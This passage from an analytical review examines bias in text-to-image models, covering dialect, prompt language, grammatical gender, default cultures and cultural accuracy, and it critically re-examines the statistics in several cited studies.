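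V also has no sign, so readers have to look at the distributions to see whether skin got darker or lighter. It treats the ten tones as unordered categories, so a shift from tone 4 to tone 5 can give the same V as a shift from tone 1 to tone 10. A difference between average tones would have shown how many steps skin tone moved on the Monk scale, but a V of 0.272 can't be converted into steps.

### How much of the effect could be chance?

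Williams and colleagues write that they prefer V to a significance test because sample size doesn't affect it. That is true of the underlying association but not of an estimate from a limited number of pictures. Random variation always makes two sets of pictures differ a little, and since V can't be negative, these differences inflate the estimate, especially when there are few pictures.

With two dialects and ten tones, chi-squared averages (2 − 1) × (10 − 1) = 9 when dialect has no effect. The smaller dimension of the table contributes a factor of 1, so chance alone gives a V of about sqrt(9/n). The following values assume that the pairs divide evenly among the nine features, each picture shows one person, and the pictures are independent.

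| Comparison | Approximate n | Typical V from chance alone | Chance exceeds this 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, all wordings | 14,568 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| One feature, all wordings | 1,619 | 0.075 | 0.102 |
| One feature, one wording | 540 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The main finding passes this check, since the overall V of 0.272 is about eleven times what chance would typically give. The results for "finna," "done" and habitual "be" are also far above the chance level. The result for "don't" is barely distinguishable from noise, which may be why the paper describes its direction in two ways.

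The evidence for a difference by gender is weaker. Williams and colleagues count four features with at least a moderate effect on pictures of men, against eight for women, and suggest that the model may be less sensitive to small wording changes when it draws men. But four of the values for men lie between 0.136 and 0.149, almost exactly what chance would produce, and several of the values for women are only moderately above the chance range. The two strongest features, "finna" and "done," have larger effects on pictures of men than on pictures of women. The abstract also mentions a shift in the gender of the people depicted, but the results cover only skin tone, grouped by the gender specified in the prompt.

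### Why did some AAE features lighten skin?

Prompts containing "ain't" or double modals such as "should ought to" shifted the images toward people with lighter skin. Williams and colleagues point out that white speakers use these forms too. Both are pervasive in dialects of the American Southeast and in Ozark English, which comes from a region of Arkansas and Missouri that is 90.8 percent non-Hispanic white. A model trained on data where "ain't" appears mostly with pictures of white people would generate white people when a prompt includes the word.

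The paper's appendix suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The two features that darkened skin the most, completive "done" and the group of forms that includes "finna," are also common in Ozark and Appalachian English, according to the appendix. Williams and colleagues restrict their claim to dialects where a feature is pervasive, which is a stricter condition than being common. But a model learns from captions on the web, and an atlas of spoken dialects may be a poor guide to who uses a form there. Counting how often the forms appear in the training captions, and recording who appears in the accompanying pictures, would test the explanation directly.

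### Is the shift welcome or harmful?

Williams and colleagues consider both harmful and benign readings of the effect. On the benign reading, the model has only learned who writes captions in AAE, and has neither created nor amplified a harm. The effect could even be personalization that leads AAE speakers to trust the system more. Williams and colleagues also suggest that if a model internally sorts people by dialect, engineers might be able to locate that pattern and use it to even out skin tones across groups, although they don't recommend using dialect itself as a remedy.

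The case against this behavior concerns prompts that aren't written in AAE. A model that draws darker-skinned people mainly in response to AAE works as though Black doctors, for example, belonged only in pictures requested by Black people. Williams and colleagues regard this as both erasure and pandering, because the model caters to AAE users while leaving people like them out of other users' images.

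The personalization argument is also weak in practice because it assumes that people's prompts reveal their dialect. Many AAE speakers switch to the standard variety when they use software. Williams and colleagues cite research in which older Black adults did this with voice assistants. A Black user who does the same with an image generator gets the SAE pictures. Users who do write in AAE get inconsistent results that few designers would choose, because "finna" makes the skin of the people in the pictures darker and "ain't" makes it lighter.

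Cramér's V can't settle the dispute because it measures only the difference between the two sets of pictures. With the same V, the erasure argument would be very strong if SAE prompts produced almost nobody with dark skin, but much weaker if they already produced a wide range of skin tones. An audit of this question should therefore report the SAE distribution as prominently as the shift. The association of AAE with one group of people would be a concern either way, since people outside that group can also use words like "finna" in a prompt.

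### Do newer models react to indirect cues?

No published study appears to have replicated *DrawL* on a newer model, and its figures can't be assumed to hold for later ones, since even successive versions of Stable Diffusion depict people differently. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan tested three versions with prompts about 93 stigmatized identities and found that Stable Diffusion XL produced skin tones 13.53 percent darker than its predecessors did.

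Two 2026 studies come close by testing other indirect cues, words that correlate with skin color or race without mentioning either. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) varied income. The researchers asked three commercial generators for an ID photo of a person in one of 210 occupations, either "from a high income family" or from a low-income one. Half of the prompts also specified a neutral expression, a plain background and no makeup, in case styling caused any difference in skin tone. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rated the 2,515 usable portraits on the Monk scale. The researchers had first tested three models on photographs with labeled skin tones, and GPT-5 mini agreed best with the labels.

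High-income prompts produced portraits with lighter skin than low-income prompts in all three generators. The stricter prompts reduced the difference only modestly. The difference was larger in OpenAI's GPT-5 Image Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than in xAI's Grok 2 Image. Because each occupation appears with both income levels, the type of job can't explain the result. The design is close to *DrawL*'s paired prompts, but the cue is more explicit because "low income" describes the person in the picture, while "finna" reflects only how the user writes.

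In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts using surnames, places and occupations, which American courts accept as indirect evidence in discrimination cases. They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] with 50 prompts of each kind, such as "a person with the last name" followed by a surname, and generated 100 pictures per prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned each person to a racial category, and the researchers compared each category's share with US census data.

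Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of skin tones but diverged most from the census overall, so a model can depict a diverse set of people and still match surnames to the wrong groups. The census gives this audit an external standard for what the images should show, whereas no such standard exists for the prompts in *DrawL*, such as a sentence about a person who is "finna" break a house of Legos.

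In these results, current models clearly react to other social cues, which makes it plausible that they also react to dialect but doesn't show that they do. Repeating *DrawL* would take little work, because its prompts are public and the experiment needs fewer than 15,000 pictures per model.

### When the prompt's language overrides its meaning

Changing a prompt's language alters far more of the text than dropping an "is," but even one letter from another script can affect the picture. When earlier researchers replaced a single letter of an English prompt with a lookalike from another script, cultural elements tied to that script appeared in the pictures. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) studied prompts written entirely in another language that also name a culture. They tested, for example, whether a model asked in Japanese for "a photo of a German person" draws a German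 or a Japanese person.

They call the second outcome "surface over semantics" (SoS), where "surface" is the language of the prompt and "semantics" is what the prompt describes. Their prompts combine 171 cultural identities with "person," "woman" or "man" in three phrasings, for a total of 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers checked and corrected translations into 13 other languages. The researchers then ran every version through seven models, using one random seed.

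A picture's score comes from comparing its embedding with two averages. The culture average covers all pictures of people from one culture, such as German, regardless of the prompt's language. The language average covers all pictures made from prompts in one language, such as Japanese, regardless of the culture named.

SoS = cosine(picture, culture average) − cosine(picture, language average)

Suppose the picture from the Japanese prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the average for German people and 0.86 with the average for Japanese prompts. Its score is −0.06, which is negative because the picture is closer to the average for the prompt's language than to the average for the people requested. The method compares pictures only with other pictures, so it doesn't depend on how well a scoring model processes Amharic text.

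Six of the seven models had a negative average. Stable Diffusion XL was lowest at −0.048, followed by Kandinsky 2.1, a bilingual Russian and English model, at −0.043. Its successor, Kandinsky 3, was nearly neutral at −0.007. The exception was AltDiffusion, which its developers trained on many languages, at 0.05. It still tended to follow the language when the prompts were in Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which its developers had not trained it on. FLUX.1 [dev] had its most negative scores for Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

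The pattern suggests that the models do this mainly when they can't interpret the prompt. If a model detects that a sentence is Japanese but can't extract its meaning, the language is almost the only information it can use. The developers of most of the tested models don't advertise support for languages other than English, so calling all of these results prejudice would be harsh, though the user still gets the wrong picture.

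The paper's main claim is that all models except AltDiffusion have a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. Holtermann and colleagues call the tendency strong when the median score for a model and language is in the lowest quarter of all such medians. Seven models and 14 languages make 98 combinations, so about 25 of them must qualify as strong, however good or bad the models are. The claim therefore shows that the worst cases are spread over six models, but not that they are bad by any fixed standard.

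Human judgments give the score some independent support. Three raters, with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds, chose the best-fitting culture from five options for each of 450 pictures. The score agreed with the majority in 74.0 percent of cases, and a method that uses CLIPScore agreed in 78.2 percent. When English prompts were excluded, the score did better than the CLIPScore method, at 79.1 percent against 76.3 percent. For English prompts alone, the score was right only 51 percent of the time. It is therefore reasonable to use the score to compare other languages with one another, but it is poorly suited to establishing how English differs from them.

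### What appears in the pictures

To see how the negative scores showed up in the pictures, Holtermann and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the pictures and searched the descriptions for words that were unusually common for one language. The prompts described only a person of some nationality, but Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and more than 68 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures for them contained trees. For Amharic prompts, over 20 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures had descriptions with words such as "arid," "sandy" or "bush." For Chinese prompts, the word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of more than 24.7 percent of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures.

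The researchers also checked the pictures for stereotypes, using an existing list of terms that people associate with each nationality. FLUX.1's pictures for Chinese prompts covered 61.9 percent of the Chinese terms, while no model covered any of the Finnish ones. This difference comes more from the list than from the models. The Chinese entries include words as general as "red," "short" and "girl," which could describe pictures of almost anyone. The only Finnish entry is "sauna," so repeated pictures of snowy forests would not count as stereotypes.

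Other languages show similar effects. *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (2024) covers 30 languages in ten scripts. Midjourney, a commercial generator, drew Indian gods when prompted in some of the scripts, and open models produced an overwhelming number of Asian women and couples.

### Should a prompt's language affect the culture in the picture?

Holtermann and colleagues treat the language's influence as an error because their prompts name a culture. When a prompt names none, it is less clear whether the language should affect the picture. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that it should, because language carries cultural connotations. They criticize current models because prompts in languages other than English often produce culturally neutral or English-biased pictures. They conclude that the models have the relevant cultural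 knowledge but don't activate it enough.

The two studies' findings about what models do can both be right. A model prompted in Japanese might draw a Japanese person when asked for a German, and an American-looking kitchen when asked for a kitchen. The studies differ on how much a prompt's language should affect the image, and a model that fully met one study's standard could fail the other's. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that the right amount of influence depends on the request. A user who asks for "the house of the president" may well mean their own country's president, while a medieval knight should look the same in every language.

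Inferring a country from the prompt's language is sensible when that language is spoken mainly in one country. It is less helpful for Spanish, Arabic or English, where the language alone isn't enough to tell which president the user has in mind. It also raises the same problem as dialect. Using Hindi as evidence that the user wants an Indian kitchen is much like using "finna" as evidence that the user wants a Black surgeon. If there is a difference, it must be that a kitchen has to belong to some place, while a surgeon's skin color has no connection to the request.

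### Grammatical gender

A language's grammar can also affect the picture. Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and the category often has nothing to do with what the noun refers to. "Die Wache" (the guard) is feminine whether the guard is a man or a woman. A model that draws more women for "die Wache" than for "the guard" is treating the word's grammatical gender as the person's gender.

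Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, collected 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, 40 each from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Of these, 111 are feminine nouns for stereotypically male roles, such as guard, and 89 are masculine nouns for concepts associated with women, such as the German "Wildfang" (tomboy). The researchers put each noun into four prompts and did the same with its translations into English and Chinese, where nouns have no grammatical gender. DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and FLUX1.1 [pro] generated 28,800 pictures. Three vision-language models then labeled the people as male or female, and a label counted only if at least two models agreed.

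Averaging the published results over the five languages and three models gives these shares of men:

| Language of the prompt | Masculine nouns, stereotypically female | Feminine nouns, stereotypically male |
|---|---|---|
| English translation | 23% | 65% |
| Chinese translation | 32% | 80% |
| Original language | 74% | 62% |

For masculine nouns, the share of men rises by 51 percentage points from the English to the original version, and it rises in every combination of language and model. For feminine nouns, the share of women rises by only about 3 points, from 35 to 38 percent. The paper's abstract and introduction give the English figure as 28 percent, which makes this gain look larger, but the results section and its table support the smaller gain.

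Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias in English hide the effect of feminine grammar, because English prompts for jobs and positions of power already produce more women. The Chinese results are consistent with this, since feminine grammar raises the share of women by 18 points compared with Chinese prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't prove this explanation.

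In the original languages, both groups of nouns produce mostly men, and the shares of men differ by only 12 points. Another possible explanation is that the models often failed to interpret the noun, so they missed the stereotype and defaulted to drawing a man, while grammar had a smaller effect. Some of the nouns would be hard to interpret in any case. The French "commérage" means a piece of gossip, not a person who gossips, so the prompt describes a human being who represents gossip.

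The models kept the stereotypes in the Chinese translations, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. But translations can be plainer than the original nouns, which the researchers chose for their unusual combination of gender and meaning. The masculine effect is large and consistent, though it remains uncertain how much of it comes from grammar alone.

The effect also differs by model. French feminine nouns raised the share of women in FLUX1.1 [pro]'s pictures by 37.7 percentage points. In DALL-E 3's pictures, the share of women was lower with feminine grammar than with English prompts for all five languages. The gap was about one point in French, 24.6 in Russian and 28.1 in German. If models simply mapped grammatical gender to a person's gender, feminine grammar should not lower the share of women.

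For many ordinary job titles, grammar and meaning are harder to separate. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested 150 occupations in nine languages. According to Saeed and colleagues, prompts with "der Arzt" or "le docteur" produced male-looking faces more than 80 percent of the time. German speakers have traditionally used "der Arzt" for any doctor, but "die Ärztin" specifies a woman, so a picture of a man isn't clearly a misreading. Still, a German speaker who uses the generic form will see fewer female doctors.

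### Language matters less in some current systems

The strongest evidence for large effects of language comes from models released between 2022 and 2025. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six newer systems, including Google's Nano Banana 2, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4.0. It examined social values instead of appearances. A prompt such as "a family setting the rules for their home" leaves open whether the parents dictate the rules or the children help write them, but the picture has to show one or the other.

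The researchers used 960 such scenes, covering six contrasts between values, such as hierarchy against equality and the individual against the group. Vision-language models judged whether each picture supported one side, the other, both or neither. The score for each contrast is

S = (only A − only B) / (only A + only B + both)

where each term is a number of pictures. If 60 pictures support only equality, 20 support only hierarchy and 20 support both, the score is 0.4 in favor of equality. On 60 pictures that people also reviewed, the automatic judgments agreed with the human majority 84.2 percent of the time.

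Switching the prompts from English to Chinese didn't reverse the preferred side of any contrast in any of the six systems. Averaged across systems, no score moved by more than 0.09. In the family scene, English and Chinese prompts produced pictures that were very similar in composition and content. Naming a country had more effect, though in most cases the preferred side stayed the same. With English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States moved the hierarchy score by 0.31.

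These systems can evidently interpret Chinese, which removes the main reason a model would rely on the language of a prompt instead of its content. Lyu and colleagues also left several systems' built-in prompt revision on, so a language model may have interpreted the Chinese before it reached the image generator. Either explanation would be consistent with the earlier errors coming largely from a failure to interpret the prompt.

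The measure behind this result could miss the kind of change that Holtermann and colleagues found, because a family sharing decisions around a table gets the same score whether the people, food and furniture look Chinese or American. Lyu and colleagues also tested Hindi and Thai on only the three commercial systems, because the open models handled those languages poorly.

*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduced LingT2I, a benchmark of 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages that covers both the content of pictures and the writing inside them. The researchers found that performance was unequal across languages and that patterns in the pictures varied systematically with the prompt's language and its cultural context.

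## Which culture appears when the prompt names none?

A prompt such as "a wedding" names no country, but the picture still has to show particular clothes, food and buildings, which reveal the model's cultural default.

### Finding a default by comparison

An auditor can look for a model's default culture by generating pictures from a prompt that names no country, such as "a kitchen," and from prompts that name one, such as "a kitchen in the United States" or "a kitchen in Korea." The auditor then checks which country's pictures most resemble those from the prompt without a country.

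Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pictures from prompts naming no country have an average similarity of 0.86 to the American set, 0.79 to the Korean set and 0.65 to the Nigerian set. Among these three countries, the default looks American, but Canada might have scored higher if the auditor had included it.

The auditor also needs to know the highest score to expect, which is the similarity between two separate batches of "a kitchen". If that similarity is 0.87, adding "in the United States" changes almost nothing. If it is 0.97, the American set is still the closest one but looks different from the default. Either way, the comparison uses only the model's own pictures, so it can't show whether the default resembles real American kitchens.

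Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used this method on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 images of "a person" and 50 of a person from each of 27 countries, then averaged the similarity of the CLIP embeddings over all pairs of images. The score was 0.77 for the United States, 0.34 for Ethiopia and 0.31 for Papua New Guinea. CLIP's own biases could distort these scores, but the researchers also compared images by eye and reached similar results.

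### Asking people in 27 countries

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a kitchen and a wedding. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected the houses, kitchens or weddings in their own surroundings. The pictures came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and half of the prompts named the participant's country.

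When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39. The United States had the highest average, 3.35, with India close behind at 3.23, and Greece had the lowest, 1.94. For DALL-E 2 alone, India ranked first. Ratings correlated with a country's population (0.64) but not with its income per head. These results don't look like a simple preference for rich Western countries, although the sample is a poor test of that. The researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries but got too few responses from most of the poorer ones, so South Africa is the only African country in the results.

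Basu and colleagues also tried to predict the rating of each Stable Diffusion picture from the most similar DALL-E 2 picture that people in the same country had rated. Guessing 3 for every picture would have been more accurate. The researchers had only four rated pictures per object and country, but the result is a reason for caution about audits that rely on image similarity alone.

### Six countries and three eras

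In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), Seo, Choi and colleagues compared pictures of China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States with pictures from prompts that named no country. The prompts cover eight categories (architecture, art, events, fashion, food, landscape, people and wildlife), divided into 36 subcategories such as house, dessert, and bride and groom.

Each prompt comes in three versions, such as "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic," "Modern house in Kenya, photorealistic" and "House in Kenya, photorealistic." If the third produces only thatched houses, the first two help an auditor tell whether the model can't draw a modern Kenyan house or just doesn't unless asked.

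The researchers tested five open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [schnell], HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. For each model, they sorted the pictures' CLIP embeddings into clusters of similar pictures and calculated what share of each country's pictures fell into each cluster. They then compared these shares between countries:

proximity = 2 × C × (1 − D) / (C + 1 − D)

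C is the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. In another invented example, three clusters hold 50, 40 and 10 percent of the pictures without a country. With base-2 logarithms for D, the proximity is 0.98 if the clusters hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the American pictures, and 0.62 if they hold 10, 30 and 60 percent of the Nigerian ones. Comparing shares takes into account the mix of pictures, which an average similarity can hide.

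Averaged over the five models, the closest match was between images from prompts that named the United States and images from prompts that named no country, at 0.892. The published examples of couples, chefs and farmers look almost the same with and without "United States" in the prompt.

However, the models' pictures of China and Korea had a proximity of 0.888, and those of Kenya and Nigeria 0.864. By this measure, pictures made without naming a country resemble American ones about as much as pictures of China resemble those of Korea. Seo and colleagues take the closeness of these neighbors as a sign that models flatten the distinctions between them. But the study didn't compare the results with real photographs, which might also place China close to Korea. It also reduced each embedding to two numbers before clustering, which discards many differences between pictures. The ranking is therefore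 better evidence of an American default than the 0.892 itself.

### A modern default

To measure whether pictures look traditional or modern, the researchers compared each one with an average embedding of traditional pictures and an average embedding of modern ones:

lean = cosine(picture, traditional average) − cosine(picture, modern average)

A negative value means that the picture is closer to the modern average. The table gives the mean for each model.

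| Model | No country | United States | China | India | Kenya | Korea | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| HiDream-I1-Dev | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
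| NextStep-1-Large | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In all five models, images lean modern when the prompt names the United States or no country. Among the other 25 pairs of country and model, only Kenya in FLUX.1 has a statistically significant lean, which is toward traditional images. Much of the contrast comes from houses, landmarks and religious rituals, which usually look traditional when the prompt names one of the other countries but often look modern when it names the United States or no country.

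The word "modern" may overstate the result for the United States. Its pictures are about as similar to the modern average as China's are. The main difference is that they are less similar to the traditional average. Judging by the formula, each average appears to pool pictures from all the countries. If so, Asian and African scenes dominate the traditional average, and an old American farmhouse could get a modern score just because it doesn't look like those scenes.

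### Do newer systems have the same default?

*Exposing Blindspots* tested only open models from 2024 and 2025. For newer systems, the closest evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose scores cover social values but not clothes or buildings. They added a sentence to their English prompts that set the scene in the United States or in China. The American setting moved the scores by a median of 0.053, and none of the 36 changes (six contrasts between values for each of six systems) was statistically significant. The Chinese setting moved them by a median of 0.137, and seven changes were significant. Scenes with no country named already scored roughly the same on these values as the American ones.

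With Chinese prompts, the medians were closer together (0.060 for the American setting and 0.092 for the Chinese one), and each setting produced one significant change. The American default in values is therefore less clear when users write in Chinese.

Two other 2026 audits examined people instead of places. In one, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic," using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96 percent of each model's pictures showed white people, but Gemini drew mostly women and GPT Image mostly men.

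*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used a vision-language model to rate pictures from 1,831 neutral prompts on a scale from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more stereotyped pictures. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 percent of its pictures but had the highest stereotype score of four models, 3.49. Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt in only 77.9 percent and scored 3.22. We shouldn't expect better prompt following to remove a default, because a neutral prompt contains no instruction on that point.

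### Can users edit the default away?

Someone who gets an American-looking wedding can ask an editing model to change it. Seo and colleagues tested this with the editing counterparts of their five generators. They gave each editor the same instruction five times, such as to change the image to represent a traditional wedding in Korea. Each edit after the first started from the previous result.

Seventeen experts, two or three per country, rated pictures of their own country. They scored the original and the results of the first, third and fifth edits from 1 to 5 on image quality and cultural representation. The researchers averaged the two scores into one human score. The table shows the changes from the original to the fifth edit, averaged for this report over the six countries in the paper's detailed results.

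| Editor | CLIPScore | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −0.7% | −3.1% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | +1.4% | −48.1% |
| HiDream-E1.1 | +1.9% | −49.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | +3.3% | −48.7% |
| NextStep-1-Large-Edit | −2.9% | −54.2% |

Across all editors, CLIPScore rose by less than 1 percent while the human score fell by about 41 percent. (The paper's text gives 44.2 percent, but its detailed results don't quite support that figure.) An auditor relying on CLIPScore would have concluded that the edits did no harm.

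A general drop in image quality could explain much of what *Exposing Blindspots* describes as an erosion of cultural fidelity. The human score combines cultural representation with image quality, and the paper doesn't publish the two separately for this test. An automatic score for visual appeal also fell, from above 4 to about 3, and had a correlation of 0.78 with the human score. The claim that standard scores stayed flat or rose therefore holds for CLIPScore but not for every automatic score.

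The human score fell by 54 percent for the United States, about as much as for Nigeria (55 percent) and far more than for India (20 percent) or Kenya (17 percent), so the damage did not fall mainly on non-Western cultures. Stable Diffusion may have done well simply because it changed the pictures less than the other editors did.

A smaller test gives more direct evidence of an American default in editing. The researchers prompted two image editors to transform pictures into the "Chinese style," the "Nigerian style" and so on. The editors often turned pictures into drawings or paintings when the target was another country, but kept them photorealistic when it was the United States. They also tended to change colors and add symbols instead of changing clothes or buildings. The researchers judged these results by eye and reported no counts.

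### What would an unbiased default be?

A similarity score can identify the closest country, but an auditor needs the share of pictures that depict each culture to measure how far the default is from a fair one. *DefaultShift* (2026) defines a default this way, as the distribution of labels over many pictures from the same prompt. Tools such as *CAIRe* (2025), which scores how strongly a picture matches any culture the auditor names, could help label the pictures.

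The auditor then needs a reference distribution to compare the shares with. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses equal shares unless the audit calls for something else, while *FairGen* (2025) leaves the choice to whoever applies its method. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, have the user declare a target and then measure the distance from it:

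error = sum of (actual share − target share)²

They apply the formula to skin tones, but it works for cultures too. Suppose two systems each produce 100 pictures of "a wedding." System A produces 60 American, 20 Indian, 15 Chinese and 5 Nigerian weddings, and System B produces 25 of each.

| Reference | Target: US / India / China / Nigeria | Error, System A | Error, System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.175 | 0 |
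| Population shares | 10 / 42 / 41 / 7 | 0.366 | 0.109 |
| User's location, United States | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| User's location, India | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.025 | 0.750 |

System B meets the first standard perfectly but misses the second by a wide margin. For a user in the United States, the order reverses and System A does better, even though the pictures are the same.

Equal shares are easy to calculate but depend on how the auditor divides people into cultures. In this example, counting the Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo as separate cultures would raise the combined target for Nigerian weddings from 25 to 50 percent. Population shares avoid this problem, because splitting a group also splits its share, but they give small cultures targets close to zero.

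The survey by Basu and colleagues asked participants to compare the pictures with their own surroundings, so it implicitly used each user's location as the standard. No fixed default can score well everywhere by that standard, because a house that looks familiar in Japan will look foreign in Greece. The average of 2.39 when the prompt named no country should therefore be compared with 3.49, the average when it named the participant's country, rather than with the maximum of 5. The 3.49 average is a better estimate of what those models could have achieved by knowing where each user lived.

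Matching images to the user's location makes sense for someone who wants a picture of an ordinary kitchen, but less sense for a textbook publisher with readers in many countries. People would also rarely see another culture unless they asked for it.

The right reference can also depend on the subject. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) consider the choice of reference a main challenge for their fairness measure, which is the largest gap for any group. They suggest equal shares of men and women for pictures of a CEO, but historical accuracy for German soldiers in 1943, whom Google's Gemini once drew as racially diverse. No such historical record determines the right reference for "a wedding".

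## How accurately do models depict a culture the prompt names?

Naming a country in the prompt improved the ratings in Basu and colleagues' survey, but the images can still be wrong in many ways. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) notes that naming the country is especially inadequate for things from underrepresented countries. Later audits therefore prompt for particular dishes, garments, buildings and customs, and check whether the details are accurate.

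### Objects and activities

CUBE (Kannen et al., 2024) is a benchmark that prompts models for images of the food, landmarks and art of eight countries. Three later benchmarks extended this approach. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade et al., 2025) introduced CultDiff, which adds clothing and includes countries such as Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, whose main languages have few digital resources. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie et al., 2025) spread a smaller set of items over 64 countries. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) introduced CULTIVate, which covers social activities such as greetings, dances and weddings.

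| Benchmark | What the prompts ask for | Countries | Items | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Food, landmarks, art | 8 | About 1,000 | 2 |
| CultDiff | Food, landmarks, clothing | 10 | 1,500 | 3 |
| CuRe | Food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations, famous people | 64 | 300 | 6 |
| CULTIVate | Nine kinds of activity | 16 | 576 | 6 |

*Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists other prompt sets that cover mythical figures, literature or dance, and one based on broad ideas such as education and health.

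A rater can compare a generated landmark with a photograph because it has one correct appearance, but an activity such as "eating at home in Iran" has several, since a family may sit at a table or on the floor around a sofreh, a cloth spread for the meal. The picture also has to show the right activity, with the people and objects arranged plausibly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, drew elephants for "elephant ant man", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors.

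### Does the picture show the right object?

CultDiff contains 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes for each country. Its prompts name the object and the country, as in "An image of plov from Azerbaijani cuisine, realistic." Bayramli and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 [dev]. Three people from each country compared the pictures of their own country with real photographs and rated similarity, match with the prompt and realism from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely").

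FLUX.1's pictures matched the prompts best for the United States and the United Kingdom. The lowest average ratings were 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing. The food and clothing ratings fall between "not at all" and "slightly," even though the prompts named the object.

The paper ranks the ten countries by how similar their generated images are overall to the photographs, with a separate ranking for each model and category. Across these nine rankings, Mexico has the best average rank at 2.3, followed by the United States and the United Kingdom, both at 3.7. Spain and Indonesia average 6.7, Ethiopia averages 7.8, and China is last at 8.9.

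Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the models favor countries with a large presence online. China's low rank fits this conclusion badly, since the researchers class the country as overrepresented. The raters may partly explain the mismatch. Each one judged a single country, so a low rank can mean that the pictures were poor or that the country's three raters were strict. The researchers also recruited half of the national groups through college communities and half through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The very low scores are therefore better evidence of failure than the exact order of the countries.

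CuRe tests how much detail a prompt needs before a model draws the right thing. Banku is a type of dumpling from Ghana. In the paper's example, "An image of banku" produces a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produces a man. The model draws food only after the prompt adds "a type of dumpling", and a Ghanaian rater would still see a generic dumpling rather than banku.

Rege and colleagues turn this into a score by comparing pictures made from the name with pictures made from the category alone. The similarity is 0.83 for pierogi but only 0.49 for banku. They then measure how far it rises when the prompt gives both:

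gain = similarity(name and category, category) − similarity(name, category)

The published version adds 0.5 to every value. A large gain suggests that the model didn't associate the name with the right kind of thing. A gain near zero suggests that it did, though the pictures could still show the wrong dumpling. The gain is more useful for explaining why a picture failed than for detecting failures. Its correlation with the raters' scores for similarity to real photographs was −0.31 to −0.37 for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, depending on the image encoder, and about zero for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

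Human ratings are also low. For each item, three people from the relevant country rated how likely the picture was to show the named thing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 2.18 out of 5, FLUX.1 scored 2.25 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 2.53. The prompts gave only the name, so this test is harder than CultDiff's.

The same people also rated whether the item in the picture could be found in their country. The averages were higher, from 2.72 to 2.99, but it is easier for an image to score well on this question. For "Hardangerbunad," a traditional Norwegian costume, one model generated a landscape of mountains and fjords. One Norwegian rated it 1 because it showed no clothing, while another also noticed the missing clothing but rated it 5 because the landscape was Norwegian.

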